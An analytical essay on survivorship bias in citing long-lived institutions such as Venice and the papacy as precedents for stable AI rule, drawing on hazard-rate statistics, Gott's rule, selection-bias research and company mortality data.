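# Survivorship bias in treating long-lived institutions as precedents for stable rule

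## The argument from long-lived institutions and what it leaves out

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while overlooking those that ended. Investors make this error when they judge mutual funds by the ones still trading, since fund companies tend to close bad funds or merge them into other funds. People make the same error about government when they cite a very old institution as evidence that a new one could last. The papacy and the Venetian Republic are tempting examples because each outlived generations of its own officeholders, and so seems to answer the old complaint that good rulers die.

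The complaint stems from the succession problem, which is the risk that when a ruler dies, power passes to someone worse or rivals fight over it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought every kind of state faced this problem. *Part II* of his *Leviathan* (1651) sorts governments by whether one man, an assembly of some or an assembly of all holds sovereignty. In a passage that SparkNotes excerpts, Hobbes adds that assemblies die as well as kings, so each form needs "an artificial eternity of life", meaning a settled right of succession. Without it, he thought, a monarch's subjects fall back into war as soon as the monarch dies. Hobbes was prescribing a remedy, and how often it has worked is a separate, historical question.

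The question has come up again because some people now expect, or want, AI systems to govern. Persistent AI rule here means government in which an AI system holds or enforces final authority and needs no successor. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. Opponents call this position "handoverism". One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), admits in *Being Against Handoverism* that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. Both sides therefore care about stability, and past institutions are an obvious source of evidence about it.

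### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from old institutions runs as follows. It is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author.

1. A good ruler dies, and the successor may be bad.
2. Some institutions, the papacy and Venice among them, outlived all their earlier members and went on ruling.
3. So rule need not end with a ruler.
4. An AI system need not die at all, and so needs no successor.
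5. So an AI that ruled well at the start could go on ruling stably.

Parts of this argument appear in print. In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman compares states and corporations to thinking machines, and mentions the Catholic Church, two thousand years old and still powerful, as an early superhuman agent made by humans. But he also writes that states and corporations "all must die eventually", and thinks modern ones resemble smart machines more than they resemble their ancient predecessors. The book therefore gives awkward support to anyone reasoning from the Church's longevity to AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on how long values and power structures persist, and argues that AI could remove it. He bases his case on what the technology would make possible, not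 on precedents such as the papacy or the Venetian Republic.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the most direct case for AI rule, on different grounds. It argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are well tested and reliably share good aims, because they could be more virtuous, cleverer and faster than people. An objector can grant all of that and still ask whether the arrangement would last. The precedents of long-lived institutions are supposed to help answer that question.

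Long-lived institutions support the argument a little. One example is enough to refute the claim that rule can never outlast a ruler, no matter how the example was chosen. The problem is the word "could" in the conclusion. If it means only that stable AI rule is possible, few people need persuading, and the conclusion does not support any course of action. If it means that stable AI rule is reasonably likely, two famous successes are not enough evidence, because likelihood depends on how many comparable attempts failed.

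The argument has a second gap, separate from selection bias. Venice and the papacy lasted by repeatedly replacing their rulers under publicly known rules, whereas rule by an AI without a successor would last by keeping the same ruler. The success of these institutions at handling succession is therefore weak evidence about whether a regime that avoids succession would last.

### What continued in Venice and in Rome

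The first doge, the Venetian head of state, is traditionally dated to 697, though many historians regard him as a legend. The Republic ended in 1797, when its Great Council voted to dissolve itself with Napoleon's army nearby. Over those eleven centuries, the title of doge and government from the lagoon continued, but the distribution of power changed greatly. Early doges ruled much as princes did, and several tried to hand the office to their sons. Later Venetians surrounded the doge with councils, limited his formal powers, and chose him through a many-layered electoral procedure that made it hard for one faction to seize the office. From around 1300, a largely closed group of noble families filled the Great Council.

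Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, is the 267th pope by the count in Fortune (2026). The Church begins the list with Saint Peter in the first century, although there is little evidence that a single bishop led Rome in the earliest generations. The office and its claim to Peter's authority have continued, though people sometimes disagreed about who was pope. Between 1378 and 1417 two rival popes, and eventually three, each claimed to be the real one. Popes also ruled a large part of central Italy for about a thousand years, but they lost the last of it to the new Italian kingdom in 1870, and since 1929 they have governed only Vatican City, which covers about half a square kilometre. Anyone who cites the papacy as a precedent for stable rule therefore has to decide whether ruling means governing a population or leading a church.

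### The shipwrecked and the bombers

The oldest well-known account of survivorship bias is in Cicero's dialogue on the nature of the gods. Someone shows Diagoras of Melos, a Greek notorious for his disbelief, portraits of people who prayed during storms at sea and came home safely, as proof that the gods care. In the translation that Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* quotes, Diagoras replies by asking "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" The portraits leave out anyone who prayed just as hard and drowned.

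Cicero has a companion story that people repeat less often. Diagoras is aboard a ship in a storm, and the frightened crew blame the weather on having an atheist aboard. He points to other ships struggling on the same course and asks whether each of them is also carrying a Diagoras. The sailors can see the comparable cases but have failed to check whether the supposed cause is present in them.

Abraham Wald's work during the Second World War shows how survivorship bias can lead to exactly the wrong practical decision. Wald was a statistician with a research group at Columbia University that studied how to protect bombers from enemy fire. Armour is heavy, so it has to go where it saves the most aircraft. Wald proposed armouring the areas where returning bombers had the fewest holes, although the natural plan was to reinforce the areas with the most. Bombers hit in the areas with many holes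 could still fly home. If enemy fire struck all over the aircraft, as Wald's reasoning assumes, then few holes in an area meant that bombers hit there had mostly not returned.

The portraits lead a viewer to overestimate how often prayer is followed by rescue, while an engineer looking at the bullet holes can mistake why bombers were lost. Someone who argues from Venice can make both kinds of mistake. They can exaggerate how often republics last, and they can credit Venice's survival to its constitution when dozens of failed republics may have had similar ones. Wald also had an advantage that historians usually lack, because the air force knew how many bombers had taken off.

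### Learning from the old

*The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, a talk by Alexander Rose, describes collecting data on the world's longest-lived institutions and looking for what they have in common. Rose gave it at an event run by the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages people to think in terms of ten thousand years. Many of the institutions are breweries, wineries, hotels and pubs, and many are Japanese firms. From these and other old things, Rose concludes that service companies can reinvent themselves more easily than companies tied to one commodity, and that systems that last are cyclical. He says universities endure partly because they must win over a new class of students every year, and Japan's Ise Shrine endures because builders reconstruct it every twenty years, which requires each generation of craftsmen to teach the next.

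These conjectures are sensible and some may be right, but his method cannot show which. If brewers and innkeepers made up a large share of the businesses founded several centuries ago, they would make up a large share of the survivors even if brewing did nothing for a firm's chances. To learn whether brewing helped, one would also need to look at the breweries that closed, and compare them with the tanneries and drapers that closed. Rose does mention failures, such as the record companies that could not adjust when customers stopped buying discs, but only as illustrations. He does not check how common the supposed advantages were in any group of institutions that failed.

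Rose suggests that anything meant to last is in most danger about one generation after it is made, when it is no longer new and not yet venerable. He may well be right, but every institution on a list of the very old survived that period, so the list includes none of the institutions that failed then.

Survivorship bias also weakens any argument against AI rule drawn from Rose's lessons. His examples of constant renewal, the shrine and the universities, seem to count against rule that never changes hands, but they come from the same sample of survivors. Anyone who distrusts that sample when it favours permanence has to distrust it here as well.

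Defenders of precedents can fairly reply that a sensible founder would copy the most durable government, not the average one. But the founder would need to know which features made that government last, and studying only survivors can't show this. Defenders might also reply that AI is so unlike a medieval city that the failures of medieval cities are irrelevant. That may be true, but it would make the successes irrelevant too, so Venice could not serve as a precedent.

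### Four terms for counting the missing

Accounting for the failures requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including failures. Farnam Street gives the example of roulette, where a bet on a single number wins one time in 38, or 2.63 per cent. A winner's vivid account doesn't change those odds. This base rate is easy to find because anyone can count the pockets on the wheel.

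Working out a base rate for institutional survival requires choosing a reference class, the set of cases treated as comparable, and that choice can determine the answer. The papacy belongs among religious bodies, among elective monarchies, and (until 1870) among the Italian states. These classes may have different survival rates, and no statistical rule determines which one is right for predicting the fate of an AI government.

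A cohort is all the institutions of one kind founded in a given period, followed whether or not they last, like the air force's record of take-offs. A study of communes follows a cohort if it includes every commune founded in a certain decade, not only the survivors. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an institution ends, given that it has lasted until then. It can change with age, as Rose's remark about the dangerous generation implies. If it falls steeply with age, a very old institution may be quite safe while a new one built on the same plan is not, and an AI government would start out new.

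### Existence, power and purpose

All four terms depend on knowing when an institution has ended, which can be unclear because three different things can last: the organisation itself, with its name and offices, its hold on power, and its original purpose.

An institution often survives after losing its power or territory. After 1870 the papacy still existed but had lost its Italian territories. Rome is a harder case. Runciman names the Roman Republic, and the Empire after it, as having lasted longer than any state that exists today. The Senate and the consuls continued under Augustus, so someone who tracks offices can see one unbroken history, while someone who tracks who could actually make decisions will say that the Republic had ended. An institution is captured when a person or faction takes over its power or changes its purpose but keeps its name and offices. A database that records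 only the dates of foundation and abolition will list a captured institution as a survivor.

Purposes can also outlive the institutions that first served them. The founders of the American republic hoped to reproduce the dignity and durability of the Roman republic, which had ended some eighteen centuries earlier. In discussions of AI, purpose may matter most. MacAskill's essay for Forethought concentrates on whether values persist, which he considers much more important than whether any particular individual or regime does. Bentham's Bulldog does not want the values to stay fixed and makes willingness to revise them a condition of handing over power, so on that view an AI that kept its first purpose unchanged for a thousand years would have failed.

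Figures on the lifespans of firms, states, republics, religious orders and reigns therefore have to be read against all three, since a long life on one count may be a short one on another. None of the three measures how well anyone governed. Hobbes, as Runciman reads him, designed a state that would run regardless of how able its rulers were, and thought rule by an idiot better than an endless violent quarrel over who should rule. Rose warns his audience that aspiring to last is "not inherently good". The argument about AI starts with a good ruler, but judged by survival alone, a cruel government that stood for three hundred years was more successful than a decent one that fell after thirty.

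## How a sample of survivors misleads, in numbers

Suppose that every republic runs the same small risk of collapse each year, regardless of its age or design. Real republics differ, but the assumption is a useful test because under it, any very old republic owes its age to luck. If luck alone can produce a republic as old as Venice, then Venice's age is not enough to show that the Venetians knew something other republicans did not.

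### Two hundred republics

When the hazard rate is constant, the share of a cohort still standing after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate and exp(−λt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λt. The mean lifespan is 1/λ. Take a mean of 220 years, a figure from research on ancient empires, and a cohort of 200 republics, a round number invented for the example. Then λ is 1/220, so each republic has roughly a 0.45 per cent chance of ending in any given year.

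The cohort has a half-life of about 152 years, and about 21 republics are left after 500 years. At 1,000 years the formula gives exp(−4.55), or about 1.1 per cent, so about two of the 200 should last that long. The chance that none does is 0.9894^200, or about 12 per cent, so there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one thousand-year republic even if no constitution is any better than another.

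Venice lasted eleven centuries. On average, 1.3 of the 200 republics would last that long, and the chance that at least one would is 74 per cent. The longest-lived of the 200 has an even chance of passing about 1,245 years, nearly six times the mean, even though it was built no better than a republic that fell within its first year.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. With a mean life of 150 years, the chance of a thousand-year republic among 200 drops to about 22 per cent, and with a mean of 100 years it is below 1 per cent. The calculation shows that a republic could last a thousand years without any special strength if there were enough attempts and the typical attempt lasted long enough. It does not show that Venice was lucky, and historians still have to find out whether those conditions held.

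Under a constant hazard, a republic that has already stood for 1,000 years can expect to last another 220, exactly as it could on the day of its founding. People tend to find this hard to accept. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) gives the example of an atom that may decay at any moment. Learning that it has not decayed yet "simply resets the clock".

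### Institutions alive at a random moment

Listing every institution that exists on an arbitrary date is much better than starting from a famous case such as Venice, but the list still over-represents long-lived institutions.

Suppose two guilds open each year, one that will last ten years and one that will last a hundred. Half of all guilds are short-lived, but on any given day about ten short-lived guilds and a hundred long-lived ones are open, so a visitor who counts them finds that 91 per cent are long-lived. The guilds on the visitor's list last 92 years on average, compared with 55 for all guilds.

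Statisticians call this length-biased or size-biased sampling. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it through a puzzle about buses. A passenger who turns up at an arbitrary moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day. Similarly, an institution that lasts ten times as long as another is ten times as likely to be there when the visitor comes. If f(x) is the density of lifespans among all the institutions ever founded, and μ is the mean lifespan, the density in the visitor's sample is x·f(x)/μ.

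Under constant hazard, the mean lifespan in the sample is exactly twice the mean of all those founded, so 440 years for the imaginary republics rather than 220. A republic that the visitor finds standing has, on average, 220 years left, because its age does not affect how much longer it will last. The process looks the same run backwards, so the republic has also already lasted 220 years on average. The distortion is larger for very long lifespans. About 5.9 per cent of the republics on the visitor's list will last at least a thousand years in total, compared with 1.1 per cent of those founded.

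Medical researchers have to correct for the same bias. *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025) deals with studies that enrol patients some time after their disease began. Such studies miss patients who died quickly, so an uncorrected analysis would make the disease look milder than it is.

The exact doubling assumes that people found new institutions at a steady rate. If they instead founded all 200 republics in the same year and the visitor arrived five centuries later, the 21 or so still standing would have a mean total lifespan of 720 years. Alexander Rose's collection of very old institutions is even more selective, because he looked for the oldest ones rather than listing whatever was still standing.

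### If the survivors really are sturdier

A reasonable objection is that institutions may differ, and the old ones may have lasted because they were better built. A small calculation shows how much truth there could be in this.

Let 90 per cent of new institutions be frail, with a mean life of 50 years, and 10 per cent sturdy, with a mean life of 500. Each kind has a constant hazard rate, 2 per cent a year for the frail and 0.2 per cent for the sturdy, and nobody can tell them apart at the founding. Out of 1,000 foundings:

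| Age in years | Frail ones left | Sturdy ones left | Sturdy share of survivors | Hazard rate of the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 122 | 82 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 16 | 67 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 400 | fewer than 1 | 45 | 99% | 0.2% |

After 200 years, about 80 per cent of the survivors are of the sturdy kind. The expected remaining life of a 200-year-old institution is about 411 years, compared with 95 for a new one. Age is therefore good evidence of sturdiness in this example, and it would also be a mistake to dismiss every old institution as merely lucky.

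But an institution's long survival is evidence about that institution. A new founder still has a one in ten chance of creating a sturdy institution, and the expected life of whatever they create is still 95 years. By assumption, nothing visible at the start shows the founder how to do better.

No institution in the example grows safer with age, even though the group's hazard rate, shown in the last column of the table, falls from 1.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The rate falls because the frail institutions drop out sooner, which moves the average for those remaining towards the sturdy rate. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, draw the same kind of curve for two groups with constant hazards of 6 per cent and 1 per cent, the frailer group making up 80 per cent of the cohort at the start. One of their illustrations is reoffending among released prisoners, which becomes less common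 the longer they have been out. Each former prisoner may settle down with time, or nobody may change after release, because some had already reformed and the others never would.

They also show that a group's hazard can fall for a while even when the risk to every member is rising, because the frailer members die out and leave the sturdier ones behind. The hazard in a set of old states can therefore fall while every one of them slowly decays. A group's hazard can also peak when no single member's does. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall, and one explanation is that some marriages weaken steadily while others were never at much risk. Rose guessed that institutions are most vulnerable about a generation after their founding. Even if data from a full cohort showed that peak, the same kind of mixture could have produced it.

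Whether age is a good sign depends on what makes institutions collapse. Noahpinion's *Does America's survival mean that it's a resilient country?* (2014) works through some possibilities. In one, each country has a fixed but unknown chance of collapsing at every war or depression, so each shock it survives should raise one's opinion of it. In another, a country can take only a certain number of shocks before it falls. Suppose that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. At the outset, the expected number is 10.5. After the country has survived ten shocks, the expected total rises to 15.5, but only 5.5 remain. Each crisis it survives raises observers' estimate of its strength, even as it gets closer to collapse. A third possibility is that the world changes while institutions do not. The Qing dynasty was good at holding southern China and defeating steppe horsemen, but collapsed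 when the threat came from industrial sea powers. All three possibilities are plausible for states, and an observer can't tell which applies from a state's long life alone.

### Guessing remaining life from present age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems to avoid these difficulties and needs only a thing's present age. He thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. There was therefore a 50 per cent chance that the Wall would last between two years and eight months and 24 years more, and it came down 20 years later.

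In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) restates the rule at 95 per cent confidence: something's future will last between 1/39 of its past and 39 times its past. In general, the chance that something will last for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), so it has an even chance of doubling its age. Gott tested the 95 per cent version on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his first paper on the rule. By July 2003 the prediction had held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one still undecided, a success rate of almost 95 per cent.

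So the rule works, at least when someone applies it to every member of a class on a date unrelated to their ages. Gott says clearly that it does not work otherwise. Discussing a set of 24 dogs, he warns against applying it only to the youngest or oldest, which are "special by definition". He also would not apply it to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

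Both warnings apply to the argument from old institutions. Someone who cites the papacy or Venice has chosen an institution for its age, as if picking the oldest dog. The date may be random, but the rule's even odds that the institution will double its age no longer follow. Persistent AI rule, if anyone set it up, would be like the wedding, because people deciding whether to begin it would be at the start by design. Its age would be zero, and multiplying zero by 39 gives no useful estimate of how long it would last.

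Gott's rule gives Venice in 1790, when the Republic was 1,093 years old by the traditional date, a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting at least 28 more years, but it lasted only seven. The miss shows how easily an example can support either side when the writer picks the case or the date. It does not refute Gott, since anyone who chooses 1790 already knows that the Republic fell in 1797.

Caves thinks Gott's rule is flawed even when used carefully. In his first paper on it, he imagines knocking at the wrong door and finding a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. By Gott's rule, she has an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains the error. It is true, though rather trivial, that half of all things in progress at a given moment are in the first half of their lives, but this applies to a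 particular thing only when its age is unknown. Once the age is known, the right procedure is to take the distribution of lifespans one already believed in, remove those shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. The chance of surviving from age t to age (1 + Y)t is then S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), which depends on the survival curve S.

In the mixture of frail and sturdy institutions, a ten-year-old institution has an 84 per cent chance of doubling its age. At 200 years the chance is 54 per cent, close to Gott's figure, and at 1,000 years it is 14 per cent. Averaged over everything standing at a random moment, the chance is exactly one half. Gott's rule is therefore right for the collection as a whole, but it greatly overstates the chances of the oldest members, which are the ones people cite as precedents. The error is even larger for the republics with a common mean lifetime of 220 years,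 where a thousand-year-old republic has a 1.1 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years.

Caves concludes that the rule is fit for use only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. Under a related idea, Lindy's law, the expected future life of things that do not perish, such as technologies, grows in proportion to their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from other civilisations might last, shows that this requires lifespans to follow a power law, with a hazard rate that keeps falling as age increases. A wide enough mixture of frail and sturdy types can produce something close to that. Data are needed to tell whether states or churches follow such a curve, and anyone who quotes Lindy's law about the Catholic Church has assumed that churches do.

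Gott concedes that records of comparable cases, where they exist, can give better predictions than his rule. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule, which uses only the time already served, predicted that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional rules and the odds of re-election, death and removal narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after that 127th day.

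### Studies that leave out the failures

Researchers in several fields have run into the problem of missing failures, mostly while trying to explain success. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the classic account for the study of governments in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She argues that studying only the countries that had a given outcome provides just half the information needed. Rose's list of old firms has the same problem.

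Geddes's main example is economic growth. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments controlled or suppressed trade unions, and inferred that weak unions helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression correlated quite strongly with growth and accounted for 56 per cent of the variation. But poor, stagnant countries had suppressed their unions just as often as fast-growing ones, and across the developing world repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation, with a slightly negative slope.

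Specialists on East Asia studied the region they knew, which happened to be growing fast, so they selected for growth without intending to. A historian of institutions can likewise select for survival by choosing cases with good archives. An order or a city that lasted six centuries had that long to keep and copy its papers, so a sample of well-documented institutions is to some extent a sample of survivors.

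Geddes also retested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which was based mainly on France, Russia and China. Part of the theory is that military threats from abroad set off revolutionary crises. Geddes took Latin American countries which, in her judgement, had the class and village structures that Skocpol thought necessary, and looked for defeats that came with invasion or lost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia, which was defeated in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. She does not say this disproves Skocpol, since the sample was not random and defeat in war is a crude measure of threat. But the evidence for the theory looked much weaker with countries that had no revolution included than it had in the three famous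 cases alone.

Her third example concerns when a study stops. The economist Albert Hirschman followed Chilean inflation up to 1961, when it was 10 per cent, down from 33 per cent two years earlier, and suggested that the competing groups in a society eventually learn that they gain nothing from inflation. Prices soon began rising fast again. A study of an institution that still exists, such as the papacy, has the same weakness, because we know only that the institution has lasted at least this long. Statisticians call this censoring.

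Some methodologists think such warnings have gone too far. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, accepts that scholars who study a few cases should worry about it, but says that misunderstandings sometimes confuse the discussion. Geddes herself accepts that close study of successes is useful for finding out how something happened and for suggesting causes, so Venetian history is still worth reading. The problem arises when the cases that suggested an explanation are also used to test it.

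In finance, the missing cases are markets and funds that closed. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, work out how a market's statistics change when analysts see it only because it survived. In the model, as Goetzmann later described it in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, prices wander at random around a trend, and a market that falls to a certain floor drops out of the record. Returns among the remaining markets look too high, and riskier markets seem to have had higher returns, because a volatile market needed more luck than a calm one to stay above the floor. Returns also look higher near the beginning of the record than near the end. A similar pattern is likely in the histories of old states. Their early decades will look unusually successful because the states whose early decades went badly are missing, and readers will be tempted to credit the founders.

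The size of the distortion depends on how many cases failed. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, challenge the use of survivorship bias to explain the high historical returns on American shares. They derive a relation between a market's chance of survival and the size of the bias, and argue that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of market failure. This is a good objection in its own field, but the same reasoning allows for a large bias with thousand-year republics, because about 99 per cent of the cohort in the example above fails before the thousand-year mark.

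Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, applied the point to management in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He argues that managers learn from the firms around them, which are the survivors of a much larger population, and that risky practices will therefore look better than they are. Suppose 100 cities follow a cautious policy and all score 0, while another 100 follow a bold policy and half score +10 and half −10. Both policies average 0. If every city at −10 then vanishes from history, the surviving bold cities average +10 and the cautious ones still average 0, so anyone comparing only the survivors will recommend the bold policy.

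Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell illustrates this by telling students that all successful executives brush their teeth. The idea came to him in a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and talent for persuading sceptics, and Denrell reflected that one would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". When he asked some experts on best practice whether they had looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success. Popular management books that study only successful firms have the same defect.

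Even a very long life does not necessarily filter out luck, so the oldest institutions may not be well designed. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this with a simulation of 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled (one point) or unskilled (no points). A firm's performance is its skill plus an amount of luck that it draws at its founding and keeps for life. In every round, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. When luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, but when extreme luck is more common than that, the share rises at first, then falls back to near its starting point of 50 per cent. In that case, firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

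This happens because the required score keeps rising. With the second kind of luck, a skilled firm is about 1.4 times as likely as an unskilled one to score above 3, so scoring above 3 is some evidence of skill. To score above 30, a firm needs enormous luck, and one point of skill hardly matters. The effect disappears if firms draw fresh luck every round, because each round then tests their skill again.

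Institutions have both kinds of luck. Wars, plagues and successions recur, so an institution that handles them for centuries is probably good at something. Venice's site in the middle of a lagoon was luck of the other kind, a single stroke that lasted eleven hundred years. So "sturdy" institutions in the mixture above may only be well placed, and a founder who copies their constitutions won't gain that advantage.

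### What one survivor can settle

A republic that lasted a thousand years proves that a republic can last that long, and that no feature it lacked is necessary for doing so. For example, the city of Venice had no defensive walls, so a republic can last a thousand years without walls around its capital.

Venice's thousand-year life is, on its own, weak evidence of how likely a republic is to last that long, because very different histories could produce one that did. Ten republics with a mean life of 500 years would include at least one thousand-year republic about 77 per cent of the time. Two hundred with a mean of 220 years would do so 88 per cent of the time, and 20,000 with a mean of only 100 years about 60 per cent. A new republic would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years in the first case, but less than one chance in 20,000 in the last.

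A second survivor also does little to identify the cause. Suppose historians record twenty features of each republic, that each feature is present in half of them, and that none affects survival. Two republics that each lasted a thousand years will still share about five of those features by chance. A reader who sees only those two will have about five explanations for their long life, all of them wrong. The evidence against these explanations is in the records of the republics that fell, which had each feature about as often.

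## Company registers and the companies that governed

Historians have no complete list of failed republics, but tax offices and stock exchanges keep nearly complete records of failed businesses, so researchers can count company failures better than those of any other institution. Most companies govern nobody, and businesses fail for different reasons than states do. Still, business records let researchers compare the few famous survivors with the other companies that started. A few companies also ruled territory, some for most of a century or longer.

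### Twenty-six thousand listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, to follow 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America at some point between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the first year Compustat has sales for it, and as dead in the year its sales reports stopped. A firm that opened in 1890 and joined the stock market in 1960 would therefore have an age of zero in 1960. If a company stopped reporting for a few years and then resumed, they treated it as one company and added up the years in which it had sales.

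They found a hazard rate that barely changed with a company's age or line of business. Marcus Hamilton, one of the researchers, told the Santa Fe Institute, where the team worked, that "it doesn't matter if you're selling bananas, airplanes, or whatever". However, fewer companies disappeared in the first few years after listing than a constant hazard would predict, and companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer.

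Companies often disappear from Compustat without failing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of exits, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent came off the exchange, and 28 per cent left for reasons that the database groups as "other". A company bought by a rival may keep its factories, staff and name, although its directors no longer decide anything important.

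These causes of exit are competing risks: any of them can end a company, and only the first to occur is recorded. When every kind of exit is counted, the researchers' simplest estimate of the hazard rate is 0.058 a year, so half of a cohort is gone in about 12 years. Bankruptcy and liquidation make up 8 per cent of exits. If only those two counted, the hazard rate would be about 0.0046 a year and the half-life about 150 years.

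The longer figure is too high, because some companies sell themselves to avoid bankruptcy, and some of the "other" exits may also be failures. But the same records can give a half-life of a decade or of a century and a half, depending on what counts as an end. Any comparison between the lifespans of firms and states therefore depends on whether the figures for states count conquest by a neighbour, which resembles a takeover, as a death.

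### Companies still alive when the records stop

Nearly 6,900 of the companies were still reporting sales in 2009, so their lifespans are censored, like the papacy's.

Dropping companies that are still trading when a study ends overstates the rate at which companies disappear. Suppose three companies list in the same year. One disappears after 4 years, another after 8, and the third is still trading when the study stops after 30. If the researcher drops the third company because its lifespan is unknown, there are two disappearances in 12 company-years, a hazard of about 0.17 a year. But the third company was also at risk of disappearing for 30 years. With those years included, there are two disappearances in 42 company-years, and the hazard is about 0.05 a year. It would also be wrong to assume that the third company disappeared in its thirtieth year, since that adds a disappearance nobody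 observed.

The same choice made a large difference in the real data. When Daepp and colleagues used only companies that had both entered and left during the study, they got a half-life of about 7 years. When they divided the number of exits by the total years that all companies had spent in the data, they got the hazard of 0.058 and a half-life of almost 12 years. They also tried the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates what share of the companies that reached each age left at that age, without assuming a constant hazard. A curve fitted to those results gave a half-life of about 10.5 years. The companies that entered in 1975 provide a direct check. Half of them had gone after almost 12 years, but the halfway point comes more than two years sooner if those that outlived the study are excluded.

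Leaving out institutions that still exist is survivorship bias in reverse. For example, a sceptic who tried to correct for Venice's fame by collecting only republics that had fallen would conclude that republics are more fragile than they are.

Ordinary survivorship bias affected the study as well. Almost no companies die in the first 20 years of the Compustat data, and every company already in the data in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. Compustat started in the 1960s, and its compilers filled in the earlier years mostly for companies that still existed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using data from 1975 onwards. The simplest estimate of the hazard fell slightly to 0.051, while the rate in the Kaplan–Meier curve rose from 0.074 to 0.090. The half-lives changed by less than two years, and the researchers concluded that the bias had little effect on their results.

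### Whether companies are dying younger

It had a worse effect on the popular claim that corporate lives are getting much shorter. *Die Another Day*, a report by Reeves and Pueschel for the Boston Consulting Group, drew that conclusion from some 35,000 companies listed in the United States. By its figures, a listed company's chance of exit within five years rose from 5 per cent in the mid-1960s to 32 per cent half a century later. The report also used Compustat, which, according to a footnote, recorded no exits in its first 15 years. Its figures therefore start in 1965, just as the database begins to include companies that had exited and a decade before Daepp and colleagues thought it safe to use. Some of the increase may be real, since many small and young companies joined the market in the 1980s and 1990s, but the 5 per cent is probably too low.

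According to the same footnotes, Daepp and colleagues pooled six decades of data, which may hide changes over time. This criticism is fair, because a hazard rate can be the same for old and young companies in any given year and still be higher in one decade than in another.

Rose claims in his talk on long-lived institutions that the average Fortune 500 company had been around for 61 years in 1950, that the figure is now 18, and that company lives are shrinking by almost a year every year. He gives no source, and the claim fails when checked. *Fortune* magazine published its first list of 500 companies in 1955. The numbers match some that the consultancy Innosight publicised in 2012 for the S&P 500 share index, but those described how long a company stays on the index, not how old it is. Innosight's 61-year figure was for 1958, when the 500-company version of the index was one year old, so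 it can only have been a projection from how slowly companies were being replaced at the time. A company can also drop off the index because others have outgrown it, and then stay in business for decades.

### Whether young firms or old ones are more fragile

The figures for listed companies leave out the first years of nearly every business, because few firms list when they open. Official registers include those years, and they show a much higher risk of early failure.

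The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks individual places of business, which it calls establishments. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports the bureau's latest figures for the state, which run to March 2026. Of the 75,380 establishments that opened in the year to March 2021, 34,036 were still operating five years later. Of those open at the start of each year, 23 per cent closed in the first year, 14 per cent in the second, 13 per cent in the third, 11 per cent in the fourth and 10 per cent in the fifth.

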